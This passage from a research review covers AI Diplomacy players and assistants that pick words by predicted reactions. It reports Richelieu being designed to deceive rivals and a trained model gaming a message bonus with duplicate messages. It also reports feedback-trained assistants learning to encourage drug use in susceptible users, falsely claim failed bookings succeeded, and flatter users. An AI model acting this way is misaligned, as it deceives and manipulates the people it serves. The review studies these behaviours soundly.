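Cicero ran a separate reaction model on each draft. Later Diplomacy players built from general-purpose language models mostly lack one. Their designers have prompted the language model to infer other players' intentions before it writes, given it a diary to keep, or rewarded it in training when its games went well. If the language model estimates how a recipient would respond to a particular message, that estimate is hidden inside it.

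### Richelieu infers intentions before it writes

*Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a player of the same name, built from a general language model such as GPT-4 without training on human games. At the start of each turn, the model studies the board, identifies likely allies and enemies, and infers each one's goals. It sets a sub-goal, such as containing a country that is growing too strong, and revises it using similar situations stored in its memory. It then negotiates and, finally, writes its orders.

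Before each message, Richelieu considers whether the other player is lying, what they really intend, whether they are an enemy, whether it needs to deceive them, and whether it needs to change the relationship. Cicero's designers tried to keep it from lying, but Guan and colleagues say Richelieu should try to deceive its enemies.

The five questions cover the recipient's current intentions and Richelieu's goals for the conversation. They don't cover how the recipient would act after reading different wordings. Richelieu is therefore closest to a plan-wording speaker, although the same language model both makes the plan and words it.

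Richelieu's memory stores messages together with the orders that followed, so it could in principle show how players have reacted to similar messages. But Richelieu searches it for cases that resemble messages it has received, not ones it might send, and uses them to judge whether the sender is telling the truth. It also considers the sender's record of honesty and, above all, whether the statement fits the intentions it had already inferred.

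Copies of Richelieu play all seven countries against one another to fill the memory. With GPT-4, this raised Richelieu's win rate from 1.5 percentage points below Cicero's to about 0.7 above, where it levelled off. Guan and colleagues explain that new games add less and less, and that a large memory may return almost identical cases.

They also added Richelieu's parts one at a time to measure what each contributes, with three copies of Richelieu playing four of Cicero. A player counts as defeated here if it loses all its supply centres or someone else wins outright.

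| Version of Richelieu | Wins | Defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| Adding a model of other players | 0.7% | 87.5% |
| Adding sub-goals | 3.3% | 65.3% |
| Adding the negotiation steps | 3.8% | 57.3% |
| Adding reflection on memory | 5.2% | 48.7% |
| Adding self-play | 6.7% | 44.4% |

With the negotiation steps, defeats fell by eight percentage points and wins rose by half a point. If each version played about 1,000 games, as was usual in these experiments, the drop in defeats is far larger than chance would produce, but the rise in wins could easily be luck. The steps also combine detecting lies with writing messages, so Richelieu may have survived more often because it was harder to fool, not because it was more persuasive. Sub-goals, which are part of strategy, made the largest difference.

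In a test by Guan and colleagues, Richelieu identified other players' relationships correctly about 86% of the time and their intentions about 75% of the time. Richelieu controlled all seven countries, so that the researchers could check its answers against the sub-goals each player stated. Players that reason by the same steps are probably easier to read than people. The test also did not measure whether Richelieu can predict how a message would change those intentions.

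### Untrained models with diaries and ratings

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets almost any language model play the full game without special training. The software describes the board in text and lists every legal move and the nearby enemy units. Each model keeps a private diary and rates every other player on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. Models with 24 billion parameters can finish a game for about a dollar.

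The diary and the ratings may help a model guess how someone will respond, but neither is a prediction. If Austria's diary records that Italy is friendly, Austria has a reason to ask Italy for support, but it still can't tell from that entry whether the request should mention that its fleet is leaving Trieste.

Duffy and colleagues tested persuasion directly by setting up a position in which all six other players considered Turkey an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to improve those relationships in one turn of negotiation using a specified method, and ran 20 trials per method. Lies and sincere apologies worked markedly more often than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which had little success. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive models, while GPT-4.1-mini had almost no effect on the other players with these methods.

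The researchers assigned the methods, so the results can't simply reflect players' tendency to apologise in friendly situations. This makes the trials better evidence of the effects of words than a record of ordinary games would be. But one small model, Mistral-Small, played all six recipients, and another model might respond quite differently. Turkey's model also didn't choose an apology by predicting that it would work, so the trials don't test whether a sender can predict the response.

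A trial counted as a success if a recipient changed Turkey's rating from "enemy" to anything better, but the recipient could do that and still attack Turkey the same turn. Orders would have been a better measure, and Mistral-Small's orders do depend on the text it is given. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote its instructions to encourage attacks, the share of its units that held their position fell from 58.9% to 24.1%.

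Conversation may also change what the sender does. OpenAI's o3 kept good relations with other players even while its army grew, and Kimi-K2 did so less well. Scores added up years survived, supply centres and a bonus for winning early. o3 led Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points in games without conversation, but by only 0.65 points in games with it, a gap that could be chance. Duffy and colleagues didn't test whether the two gaps differ by more than chance, but they suspect that o3's friendships made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. Cicero's designers set how much past conversation affected its own orders by choosing λ, but nobody sets that weight in a language-model player, where the same model makes the promises and writes the orders.

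### How reward can shape messages without a reaction model

A model can also learn which messages work from the results of its games. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-235B-A22B, a language model with 235 billion parameters, changed as it learned Diplomacy this way.

The model earned one point for each supply centre it gained and lost one for each it gave up, with a further 0.2 for every centre above its starting number. It also earned 0.02 for each message it sent in turns when units move. The model played groups of 16 games from identical starting conditions. If R is a game's total reward and R̄ is the average for its group, training used the difference

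A = R − R̄.

When A is positive, training makes what the model wrote in that game more likely, and when it is negative, less likely.

Suppose the average reward in a group of games is 2.0. In one game the model, playing Austria, asks Italy for support, gets it and ends with a reward of 3.1. In another it mentions that its fleet is leaving Trieste, loses Trieste and ends with 0.9. Training reinforces the first message and discourages the second. After many such games, the model will tend to write what a planner using V(m) would choose, although no part of the system predicted what Italy would do.

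This avoids one weakness of Cicero's filter, because the reward depends on how recipients actually responded rather than on a model of them. But a single reward covers the whole game, so if the model sends a pointless message and then plays well, training reinforces the message along with the orders. Such accidents should average out over enough games, though the model played only 3,200 in each of two training runs, which cost about $30,000 in total.

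Training also lacked a penalty, such as piKL's KL term, for drifting from the model's original behaviour. The model could therefore adopt any style that happened to accompany high rewards, and it increasingly wrote as an emperor, with royal titles and references to Napoleon.

Under the message bonus, sending fifty messages earned as much as capturing a supply centre, whatever the recipients did. Late in training, the bonus led the model to send duplicate messages. The model also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a habit that spread from a rewarded action to a similar one.

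### Which changes in behaviour passed the test

To find changes like these, Yan and colleagues ran the text of 900 games through a second language model. They used a *sparse autoencoder* to break that model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which match recognisable themes. They then looked for features that became more or less active as training progressed, and grouped related ones into hypotheses. They also had language models summarise the games and suggest hypotheses from the summaries.

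They then tested whether each hypothesis helped a language-model judge tell early text from late text. The judge saw two short excerpts, one from the first five training steps and one from the last five, and had to put them in order, once with the hypothesis and once without. Of the 29 hypotheses from grouped features, 26 helped significantly, compared with 9 of 20 from single features and 3 of 14 from summaries. The hypothesis about the imperial persona raised the judge's accuracy by 47 percentage points, and one about asking questions to gather intelligence raised it by 44.

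A hypothesis about proposing pacts while secretly planning to attack the same players did not pass. In a separate test with 32 volunteers, people who read that deception increases with training chose the later excerpt 25% of the time, 23 points lower than with no hypothesis. Hypotheses about increasingly aggressive messages and a growing appetite for risk also made people less accurate.

This is weak evidence that the model did not become more deceptive. The volunteers gave 277 answers on 18 hypotheses, about 15 per hypothesis, and gave only some of them after reading the hypothesis. The excerpts were also only 250 tokens long, less than a page, so they would seldom contain both a promise and the betrayal that follows. A reader needs the plan or the later orders to recognise a false promise, but can recognise a royal title in a single sentence.

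Passing the test also doesn't mean that a habit helped the model persuade anyone. The imperial style could have spread because other players gave way to it, or because it happened to appear in games that the model won through good moves. Rewards can evidently rise or stall for reasons unrelated to persuasion. One of the two training runs stopped improving, and the clearest early difference was that its model had not learned to use the command that ends a phase.

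Yan and colleagues came closer to a causal test by adding ten of their hypotheses, as advice with examples, to the instructions of an untrained model playing France. Its average score over ten games was 43.65 with the advice and 38.20 without it. They report a clearly significant difference (t = 2.91), but if the spreads they give (8.06 and 2.24) are standard deviations, ten games per condition yield a t of only about 2.1, which is borderline. The advice also covered moves, such as concentrating on Germany and opening boldly, so the messages may have contributed little to the gain.

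| Player | Where a prediction of other players sits | How it arrives at its words |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | In a separate planner that also evaluates drafts | A language model writes drafts for a plan, and filters discard some |
| Richelieu | In the prompt, as inferred intentions | The language model writes with a sub-goal in mind |
| Models in the software of Duffy and colleagues | In the model's own reasoning, with a diary and ratings to draw on | The language model writes directly |
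| The model studied by Yan and colleagues | Nowhere explicit | The language model writes directly, after training has favoured text from successful games |

Predictions from Cicero's planner are easier for outsiders to check than those made inside a trained language model. The planner produces a probability for each of England's possible orders, and researchers can compare these probabilities with England's actual orders. To learn what reaction a language model predicts to a message, they have to ask the model or experiment on it.

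### How well do language models predict the next board?

A language model that picks its words for their effect has to anticipate other players, whether or not it does so explicitly. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, measured this ability by having language models predict the next position in human Diplomacy games. Let *a* be one player's orders, *b* the orders of everyone else, and *o* the next board. For a given position,

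P(o | a) = Σ P(b | a) · P(o | a, b),

where the sum runs over everything the others might do. The last factor is just the rules of the game, which allow only one result once all the orders are known. The factor before it is a prediction of the other players, and plays the same part as π(b | m) in the value of a message.

In one version of the task, the model receives every player's orders and only has to apply the rules. In the other, it receives only one player's orders and has to predict the rest. A prediction counts as correct only if it gets every unit and supply centre right. Ni and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 20,000 examples from games without messages, and tested GPT-6-Sol without this training.

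| Model and type of turn | All orders given | Other players' orders hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all turns | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, turns when units move | 30.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, retreats and builds | 100.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-6-Sol, all turns | 40.5% | 7.5% |

Most of the 20.8% comes from retreats and builds, when players have few choices. In turns when units move, Qwen3-8B did no better than a rule that carries out the known player's orders and assumes everyone else stays put. That rule was right 1.9% of the time. With 320,000 examples, the model nearly mastered the rules, reaching 93.8% when given all orders. When the other players' orders were hidden, it reached only 24.4% overall and stayed at 1.9% in turns when units move.

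GPT-6-Sol's low score partly reflects trouble with the rules. When Ni and colleagues had it write down the other players' orders and let a program work out the result, its score rose from 7.5% to 17.1%. They also ran it with low reasoning effort, so the result doesn't show how well the strongest current models could do.

### Plans that work only in the model's imagination

Such errors matter more when a player relies on the predictions to plan. In another experiment, DipNet, a program that imitates human players, chose one country's orders over ten phases while a language model simulated everything else. Ni and colleagues then replayed those orders in a real game against DipNet opponents. They counted a plan as successful if the country finished with at least as many supply centres as it started with.

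With Qwen3-8B as the simulator, 82.8% of plans succeeded in the simulation but only 42.2% in the real game. For GPT-6-Sol, the figures were 83.6% and 39.8%. DipNet, playing directly in the real game, succeeded 65.0% of the time, though this comparison is slightly unfair to the simulated plans because a replayed plan can't adapt when the board turns out differently. When the simulator received everyone's orders, Qwen3-8B's plans succeeded 55.6% of the time in the simulation and 50.6% in the real game, so most of the overestimate came from mispredicting the other players.

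Ni and colleagues also had a language model choose the best of several sets of orders. Having more options helped when the other players' moves were known. When they weren't, the model's predicted gain from its choice kept growing with the number of options, but the real gain did not. The same problem justifies Cicero's more cautious approach of discarding the worst draft messages instead of sending the one rated best. The experiment tested only orders, but the same reasoning applies to messages.

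Another test comes even closer to comparing drafts. The researchers changed one player's orders and asked the model how the next board would differ. When the change made no difference, Qwen3-8B still predicted one 59.6% of the time if the other players' orders were hidden, and 29.4% of the time if they were given. The model seems to predict the other players' orders anew for each version, so part of the difference it predicts is noise. A model that compared two drafts this way might choose one only because it happened to predict friendlier orders from England when evaluating it.

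### Do messages improve the predictions?

These results all come from games without conversation. Ni and colleagues repeated the prediction task in games with messages, giving the model every message the player had sent or received that turn. They also ran a version with the text blanked out, to separate the effect of what the messages said from the effect of their having been sent.

| Model | No messages | With messages | Text blanked out |
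|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on such games | 18.3% | 18.2% | 17.6% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 8.9% | 11.1% | 10.2% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 6.8% | 6.9% | 7.1% |

Only GPT-6-Sol improved noticeably, by 2.2 percentage points, and 1.3 points of that gain remained when the message text was removed. A blank message may still reveal who is talking to whom. The words account for the other 0.9 points, or about 18 of the 2,000 test cases. That part of the gain came in retreats and builds, not in the turns when units move.

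Matching the whole board is a very coarse test of one message, so it can't show that messages hardly affect what players do. Suppose the other players have 20 units, and a model predicts each unit's order correctly 46% of the time, about DipNet's accuracy. If the errors were independent, all 20 predictions would be right about once in 5.5 million boards. A message that raised the chance of Italy's support order from 0.2 to 0.6 would triple the chance of a perfect match involving that order, but that increase would still not show up in 2,000 test cases.

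Real match rates are higher than that because different orders can produce the same board. An army whose attack fails stays where it was, just as if it had held. But this makes whole boards even less suitable for studying messages. If Austria's attack would have succeeded without help, you can't tell from the board whether Italy gave the support it promised.

DipNet predicted 45.9% of the other players' individual orders correctly, compared with 30.7% for Qwen3-8B. But in turns when units move, its predictions gave the right board only 0.1% of the time, compared with 1.8% for Qwen3-8B. Board accuracy is closer to what a sender needs to know.

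The coarse measure doesn't explain everything, though. Ni and colleagues also scored the share of other players' orders that each model got right, and messages raised this by only about one point, from 47.0% to 47.9% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 31.8% to 32.9% for GPT-6-Sol. This share still covers all six other players, most of whom may not have exchanged messages with the player that turn, and 44% of the test cases had no messages. An average over such cases can stay almost flat even if a few messages matter a great deal, as England's three replies did for Cicero's predictions. Qwen3-1.7B also learned from only 20,000 examples, while Meta's researchers had 12.9 million messages.

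### Changing one message and nothing else

A more precise experiment would keep the position and earlier conversation fixed, vary one message, and measure how the recipient's choice changes. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) did this in much simpler games. Two copies of a small language model repeatedly chose between two actions, and in some games they sent each other a sentence before every round.

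The researchers kept the history of recorded games fixed and varied only the latest message, showing the recipient its partner's real message, unrelated text or nothing. They then measured the probability the recipient gave to each action. In another experiment, they combined the partner's last move with a standard message that stressed either mutual benefit or self-interest. The message's effect on how steady the recipient's choices were depended on the partner's last move, so a reaction model that used only the words would miss it.

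Messages made players much steadier in complete games. Players changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. But in 5 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, messages made players less steady.

The same method would work in Diplomacy when the recipient is a program. Researchers could keep the position fixed, replace Austria's plain request with the one that mentions Trieste, and compare how likely Italy is to send support. A human player would remember the first message when reading the second, so with people researchers would have to assign messages at random over many games.

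### What records of human games can show

Without such an experiment, records of human games show only which words go with success. Li and colleagues found that all eight negotiation tactics they studied correlated with gains in supply centres. But players who write a lot use all of them more. When the researchers put the tactics and message length into one regression, discussing moves and building rapport were still positively linked with gains, but the links for reassurance, reasoning, sharing information and personal thoughts turned negative.

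Neither result shows the effect of adding a reassuring sentence. Reassurance may look helpful when considered alone because active players use it, and harmful in the regression because players reassure their allies when things are going badly.

Li and colleagues describe a game in which Turkey proposed that Russia attack Warsaw or Moscow. Russia attacked both, with Turkish support for the attack on Moscow, and Li and colleagues treat the matching orders as evidence of successful persuasion. But Russia had asked Turkey that same turn to support a move into Moscow, so it may have wanted Moscow anyway. Turkey's promise of support could still have made the difference, though we can't tell from the record whether it did.

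Li and colleagues also trained three language models on 18,420 messages from turns in which players gained supply centres. The models' tactics became more like people's, but the researchers didn't have the models play. Selecting messages by what followed them resembles the reward training that Yan and colleagues used, but Yan and colleagues' model tried out its own messages and could learn that one didn't work. Li and colleagues' models only imitated messages from turns that went well, whether or not the messages were the reason.

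### Working out what the sender stands to gain

A value function offers another way to compare what happened with what might have happened. The lie detector built by Wongkamjan and colleagues does this for the recipient of a proposal. Suppose Austria asks Italy for support into Serbia but really plans to take Trieste. Let *a* be Austria's real plan and *a′* what it promises, and let *b* be Italy's own plan and *b′* what Austria requests. If u is the expected value for Italy and v the expected value for Austria, the detector's three numbers are

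Bait = u(a′, b′) − u(a′, b),

Switch = u(a′, b′) − u(a, b′),

Edge = v(a, b′) − v(a, b).

In an example with invented values, Italy expects 0.18 if both sides keep the deal, 0.15 if it follows its own plan while Austria keeps the deal, and 0.11 if it keeps the deal and Austria takes Trieste. The bait is 0.03 (0.18 − 0.15) and the switch is 0.07 (0.18 − 0.11). If Italy keeping the deal raises Austria's expected value from 0.10 to 0.15, the edge is 0.05.

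The edge is also part of the arithmetic of message planning. If Italy will either comply or follow its own plan, the request improves on silence by

V(m) − V(silence) = [π(b′ | m) − π(b′ | silence)] · Edge.

If the request raises the chance of compliance from 0.2 to 0.6, Austria gains 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.020. The detector calculates only the 0.05 edge, not the change in probability, because it assumes that Italy complies. Italy can therefore work out what Austria stands to gain without predicting how persuasive the message is. The sender's task is harder because Austria has to predict Italy's response.

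Wongkamjan and colleagues compared this detector with a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which they asked whether each message was deceptive. Even with a description of the board and Cicero's prediction of the sender's orders, Llama flagged nearly half of all messages. Only 80 of the 1,000 test messages were lies, so at most about one in six of Llama's warnings could have been correct. The detector missed most lies, but nearly all of its warnings were correct.

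A large edge doesn't prove that a proposal is dishonest, because an honest request for support also benefits the sender. The switch is more informative, since it measures how much Italy would lose if Austria broke its word. But a large switch doesn't prove dishonesty either, because an honest ally may ask Italy to take the same risk.

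## Do AI assistants choose words for their effect on users?

An ordinary chat assistant has no step like Cicero's value-based filter, which uses a separate calculation to predict how the recipient will react to each of several drafts. But its training may have favoured replies that affected people in a certain way, and researchers have built assistants that choose or revise drafts using predicted reactions. Evidence for one of these things is easily mistaken for evidence for another, so this section considers three claims about a model separately.

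- The *ability claim* is that the model can predict how a user will respond to a particular reply.
- The *reward claim* is that its training favoured replies according to how users responded.
- The *selection claim* is that, when it answers, a prediction of the user's response determines which words it sends.

Each claim can be true without the others. The Diplomacy player that learned from the results of its games fits the reward claim, although nobody showed that it predicted other players' reactions. Cicero fits the selection claim, but its designers never rewarded its language model for the effects of its messages.

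### What an assistant has in place of Cicero's parts

| Part | In Cicero | In an ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction model | Anchor policy combined with piKL | No separate part, though the language model may have learned to predict users' replies |
| Value of outcomes | Value function for the board | A score used in training, usually absent when the assistant replies |
| Draft generator | Language model that words an intent | The language model itself, which usually writes one reply |
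| Selection rule | Value-based filter | Usually none at the time of the reply, but training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely |

The score in the second row often comes from a *reward model*, which developers train on people's judgements to estimate how much someone would like a reply. This is a narrow reaction model, because it predicts only a rating. An assistant that reasons before it answers may also consider several wordings, but it does this itself, without a separate component.

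Developers can add the missing parts. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 system that advises a person on what to say to someone else. Language models write candidate messages, build profiles of the audience and simulate how the audience would react to each message. The system then recommends the best one. It has all four of Cicero's parts, but the person decides whether to send the message.

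### Rewarding a reply for what happens later

Assistants often answer an unclear request at once, because their training scores each reply by itself and a clarifying question looks less helpful than a full answer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, scored replies by how the rest of the conversation went. Let *h* be the conversation so far, *m* a reply, *f* a possible continuation and R the score of the whole conversation. The reply's value is then

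V(m) = Σ P(f | h, m) · R(h, m, f),

where the sum runs over possible continuations. This is the formula for message planning, with a continued conversation in place of a Diplomacy player's orders. R combines success at the task with a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write.

To estimate V(m), the researchers had GPT-4o-mini play the user for a few more turns. In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model wrote code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The trained model asked about such choices first. A judge that rated only the immediate reply gave the code a higher rating, but the question scored higher when the simulated later turns were taken into account.

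Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, in this way. It did 18.5% better on average at writing, coding and maths tasks than the same model instructed to ask questions. Its accuracy in maths rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. The researchers then had 201 people write documents with one of the assistants. Compared with those who used the untrained model, people who used the trained one were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time.

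After training, the model also asked for clarification more often when the question was already clear. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

CollabLLM supports the reward claim. Its simulations run only during training, so the finished assistant writes its reply without comparing drafts. Wu and colleagues also did not test whether the assistant could predict a user's response, since GPT-4o-mini supplied the user responses in the simulations.

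The score R here mostly reflects what the user wants, but the same method works with any score. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) rewards a customer-service chatbot for getting a target piece of information from a simulated user and penalizes it when the user refuses or gets annoyed, so the chatbot learns how much it can ask before users object.

### Revising a draft after predicting the reply

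Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, built an assistant that comes much closer to Cicero's filter. It writes a draft, then predicts the user's reply and writes it out. Fixed rules that look for certain phrases label the predicted reply as satisfied or unsatisfied. If the label is "unsatisfied", the assistant revises the draft, up to three times, and shows the user only the last version. It can also skip this procedure and ask a question.

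The researchers trained the assistant on practice conversations with a larger language model playing the user. After each conversation, they asked the simulated user how it would have replied to drafts it had not been shown, and trained the assistant to predict those replies too. Cicero's designers had only the messages that people had chosen to send. A simulated user can respond to several drafts at the same point in a conversation, which makes it easier to learn the effect of the wording itself.

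The table compares this assistant with a version that followed the same steps but had no training in prediction. The match score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words the predicted and actual replies share.

| Measure | Version | Maths | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | With prediction training | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |
| Task score | Without it | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
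| Match with the user's reply | With prediction training | 19.7 | 43.8 | 35.8 |
| Match with the user's reply | Without it | 14.0 | 12.8 | 15.8 |

Zeng and colleagues repeated the comparison without a penalty for taking up the user's time, and prediction training again raised all three task scores. Most of the six gains across the two comparisons are small relative to their standard errors, but no score fell. With the penalty, simulated users also sent 8% fewer replies in coding and 17% fewer in writing.

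This assistant fits the selection claim by design, and the better matches support the ability claim for simulated users. The reward claim holds only weakly, because the reward is the task score minus a very small deduction for the user's effort.

The simulated users also had information that real users lack. In maths, they could check a draft against the correct answer, so the assistant could satisfy them only by being right. People usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so an assistant that revises its drafts until it expects a satisfied reply could settle on a wrong answer that sounds convincing. Zeng and colleagues call a study with human users the most important next step.

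### Predicting an answer in order to learn from it

Choosing words by the expected response doesn't always mean trying to change what the user wants. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal*, built a shopping and film assistant that starts with 300 candidate items and has five turns to find the one the user has in mind. It chooses its questions partly by their *expected information gain*,

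G(q) = H − Σ P(o | q) · H(o),

where H measures the assistant's present uncertainty about the item, the sum runs over the possible answers *o* to question *q*, and H(o) is the uncertainty left after that answer.

Suppose four films are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. A question that splits them two and two removes 1 bit whatever the answer, while one that separates one film from the other three removes only about 0.81 bits on average. The assistant also simulates several turns ahead, so it can choose a question that makes the next one more useful.

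Cicero's filter did not include what the answer might reveal in a question's value. Ling and colleagues' assistant fits the selection claim because it uses predicted answers to help choose its questions, but it gains nothing by making the user prefer a different film. Whether such prediction serves the user depends on what the assistant counts as a good outcome.

### Sending the most persuasive of twelve replies

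Cicero's designers never separately tested whether choosing among draft messages by their predicted effect changes what people do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a closely related test on people's opinions. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with language models that the researchers had told to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

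For some conversations, the researchers added a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the chatting model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the software sent the one predicted to move the person's opinion most. This is much stronger selection than Cicero's filtering, which only removed its worst drafts.

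Participants were assigned at random, so the difference in persuasion measures the effect of the method. The first two rows below are for open-weight Llama models, and the last compares two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released seven months apart.

| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims rated accurate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks each reply | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on 9,270 persuasive conversations | +0.26 | +4.89 |
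| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The reward model raised the smallest of these Llama models' persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training a model to imitate successful conversations brought no clear gain in persuasion. Such a model also copies the parts of a conversation that made no difference, while the reward model compares replies to the same person at the same point in the conversation.

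A simple approximation shows what limits the method. If the candidates' real effects and predicted effects both follow a bell curve, sending the top-scoring one of *k* candidates improves a single reply by about

ρ · σ · e(k),

where σ is how much the candidates' real effects vary, ρ is the correlation between predicted and real effects, and e(k) is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20. Adding eight candidates therefore helps by only 15%, but halving the variation halves the gain. This may be why the reward model added only 0.63 points for commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves less to choose from.

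When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, so the loss of accuracy doesn't mean that false claims persuade better. Across the experiments, each additional factual claim of any kind was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore think that the inaccuracy may be a by-product of making more claims. But the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at this rate would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it added to persuasion.

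The method fits the selection claim by design. Its results with real people also support the ability claim, but the ability belongs to the reward model rather than to the model that wrote the replies. The reward claim doesn't apply, because the researchers never trained the writing model on the reward model's scores. The newer version of GPT-4o is more persuasive than the older one, but outsiders can't tell which change in training caused this, so it doesn't establish the reward claim either.

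### Choosing content by what the listener knows

A program can also choose what to mention by estimating the listener's beliefs, without predicting a reaction. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BEDA*, start with a list of facts about the situation. A small trained model estimates two things about each fact E, namely the probability that it is true and the probability that the listener knows it. For a small tolerance ε, the program may use a fact against an opponent if

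P(E) ≥ 1 − ε and P(listener doesn't know E) ≥ 1 − ε.

To cooperate, BEDA picks facts that are probably true and that the listener probably knows. An unmodified language model then puts the chosen fact into words. Like Cicero before it filters its messages, BEDA plans first and then words the plan.

Even the hostile version requires the speaker to believe the fact it states, so it formalises part of how to mislead someone by choosing among true statements. In one game, a keeper tries to make a burglar open the wrong container. With GPT-4.1-nano as the keeper, BEDA raised the share of burglars misled from 52.7% to 73.3%, but only to 59.3% when it used random guesses about the burglar's knowledge. In a cooperative game where two players look for a mutual friend, BEDA raised GPT-4's success rate from 75.0% to 82.5%, but a small Qwen model's rate fell slightly.

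BEDA supports a weaker version of the claim that AI assistants choose words for their effect on users. Its program decides what to say by estimating what the other player believes, not by predicting how that player will respond. The other player in its games was always a language model.

### Manipulation aimed at a few users

In the studies so far, researchers added a prediction of the listener on purpose. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, asked what a model learns if training simply rewards a user's approval, such as a thumbs-up. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. Over several rounds, it talked to simulated users, and other language models supplied the users' ratings. Training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

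The researchers set up 128,000 opening situations of four kinds, in which they expected approval and the user's interests to conflict.

| Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user talks about a harmful temptation, such as drug use | Encourage it |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Say that the booking went through, or talk the user out of the trip |
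| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| A user asks a politically loaded question | Agree with the user's views, however extreme |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. In the booking case, the user couldn't see that the tool had failed, so lying got a higher rating than telling the truth.

Most people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues ran another version of the first situation in which only some users did. They described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their drug use while giving everyone else sensible advice. It also did this when the descriptions didn't say that these users were gullible.

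To see why such a small group is enough, suppose that, on average, susceptible users rate encouragement 0.9 and caution 0.3, while other users rate encouragement 0.1 and caution 0.7.

| Behaviour | Average rating with 2% susceptible users |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 0.116 |
| Caution everyone | 0.692 |
| Encourage only susceptible users | 0.704 |

If the model can tell the groups apart, it gets the best rating from each separately, so the size of the susceptible group doesn't change which behaviour rates highest. A smaller group only provides fewer training examples. The average rating rises by 0.012, which a developer could easily mistake for an ordinary improvement. Standard tests are unlikely to reveal the problem, since with 2% susceptible users the trained model scored the same as the original on tests of flattery and toxic language.

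Williams and colleagues also tried removing harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking case, this stopped the lies, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

This experiment clearly supports the reward claim. The model could also tell users apart, but it might have learned that certain descriptions call for encouragement without predicting anyone's response. To look for such predictions, the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning. It often justified manipulating users by claiming it was for their own good, even though it had never been trained on written reasoning. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it chooses its words, so the selection claim remains open.

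The main limitation is that the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and they concede that the feedback in some situations is unrealistic. The experiment shows what a model will learn from training if some people reward harmful replies, but it doesn't measure how many people do.

### From simulated approval to real products

*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) later found similar side effects in models trained to win over simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media. In all three, better performance came with more misaligned behaviour, even though such behaviour wasn't part of the training objective.

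A milder version happened with real users in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too eager to please. According to *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), the company blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". This supports the reward claim for a widely used assistant, but the problem was general flattery rather than manipulation of particular users.

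Ratings are scarce, so some developers use what people do next as feedback. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on users' follow-up messages, sorted by how satisfied the user sounds. If a user writes "That's helpful" and builds on the answer, that counts as evidence that the answer was good.

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its stated goal was engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much. Among other things, the team trained one model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, and another to predict a thumbs-up. For a reply *m*, the first of these estimates

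V(m) = P(user continues | m),

which is the value of a message to a sender who cares only about whether the conversation goes on. The team used both predictions to help choose which replies went into the training data. The main score came from paid annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging.

Meta tested each new version against the previous one for a week on randomly chosen groups of users. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how widely people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them. These tests compared whole versions, so they don't show how much the two predictions contributed.

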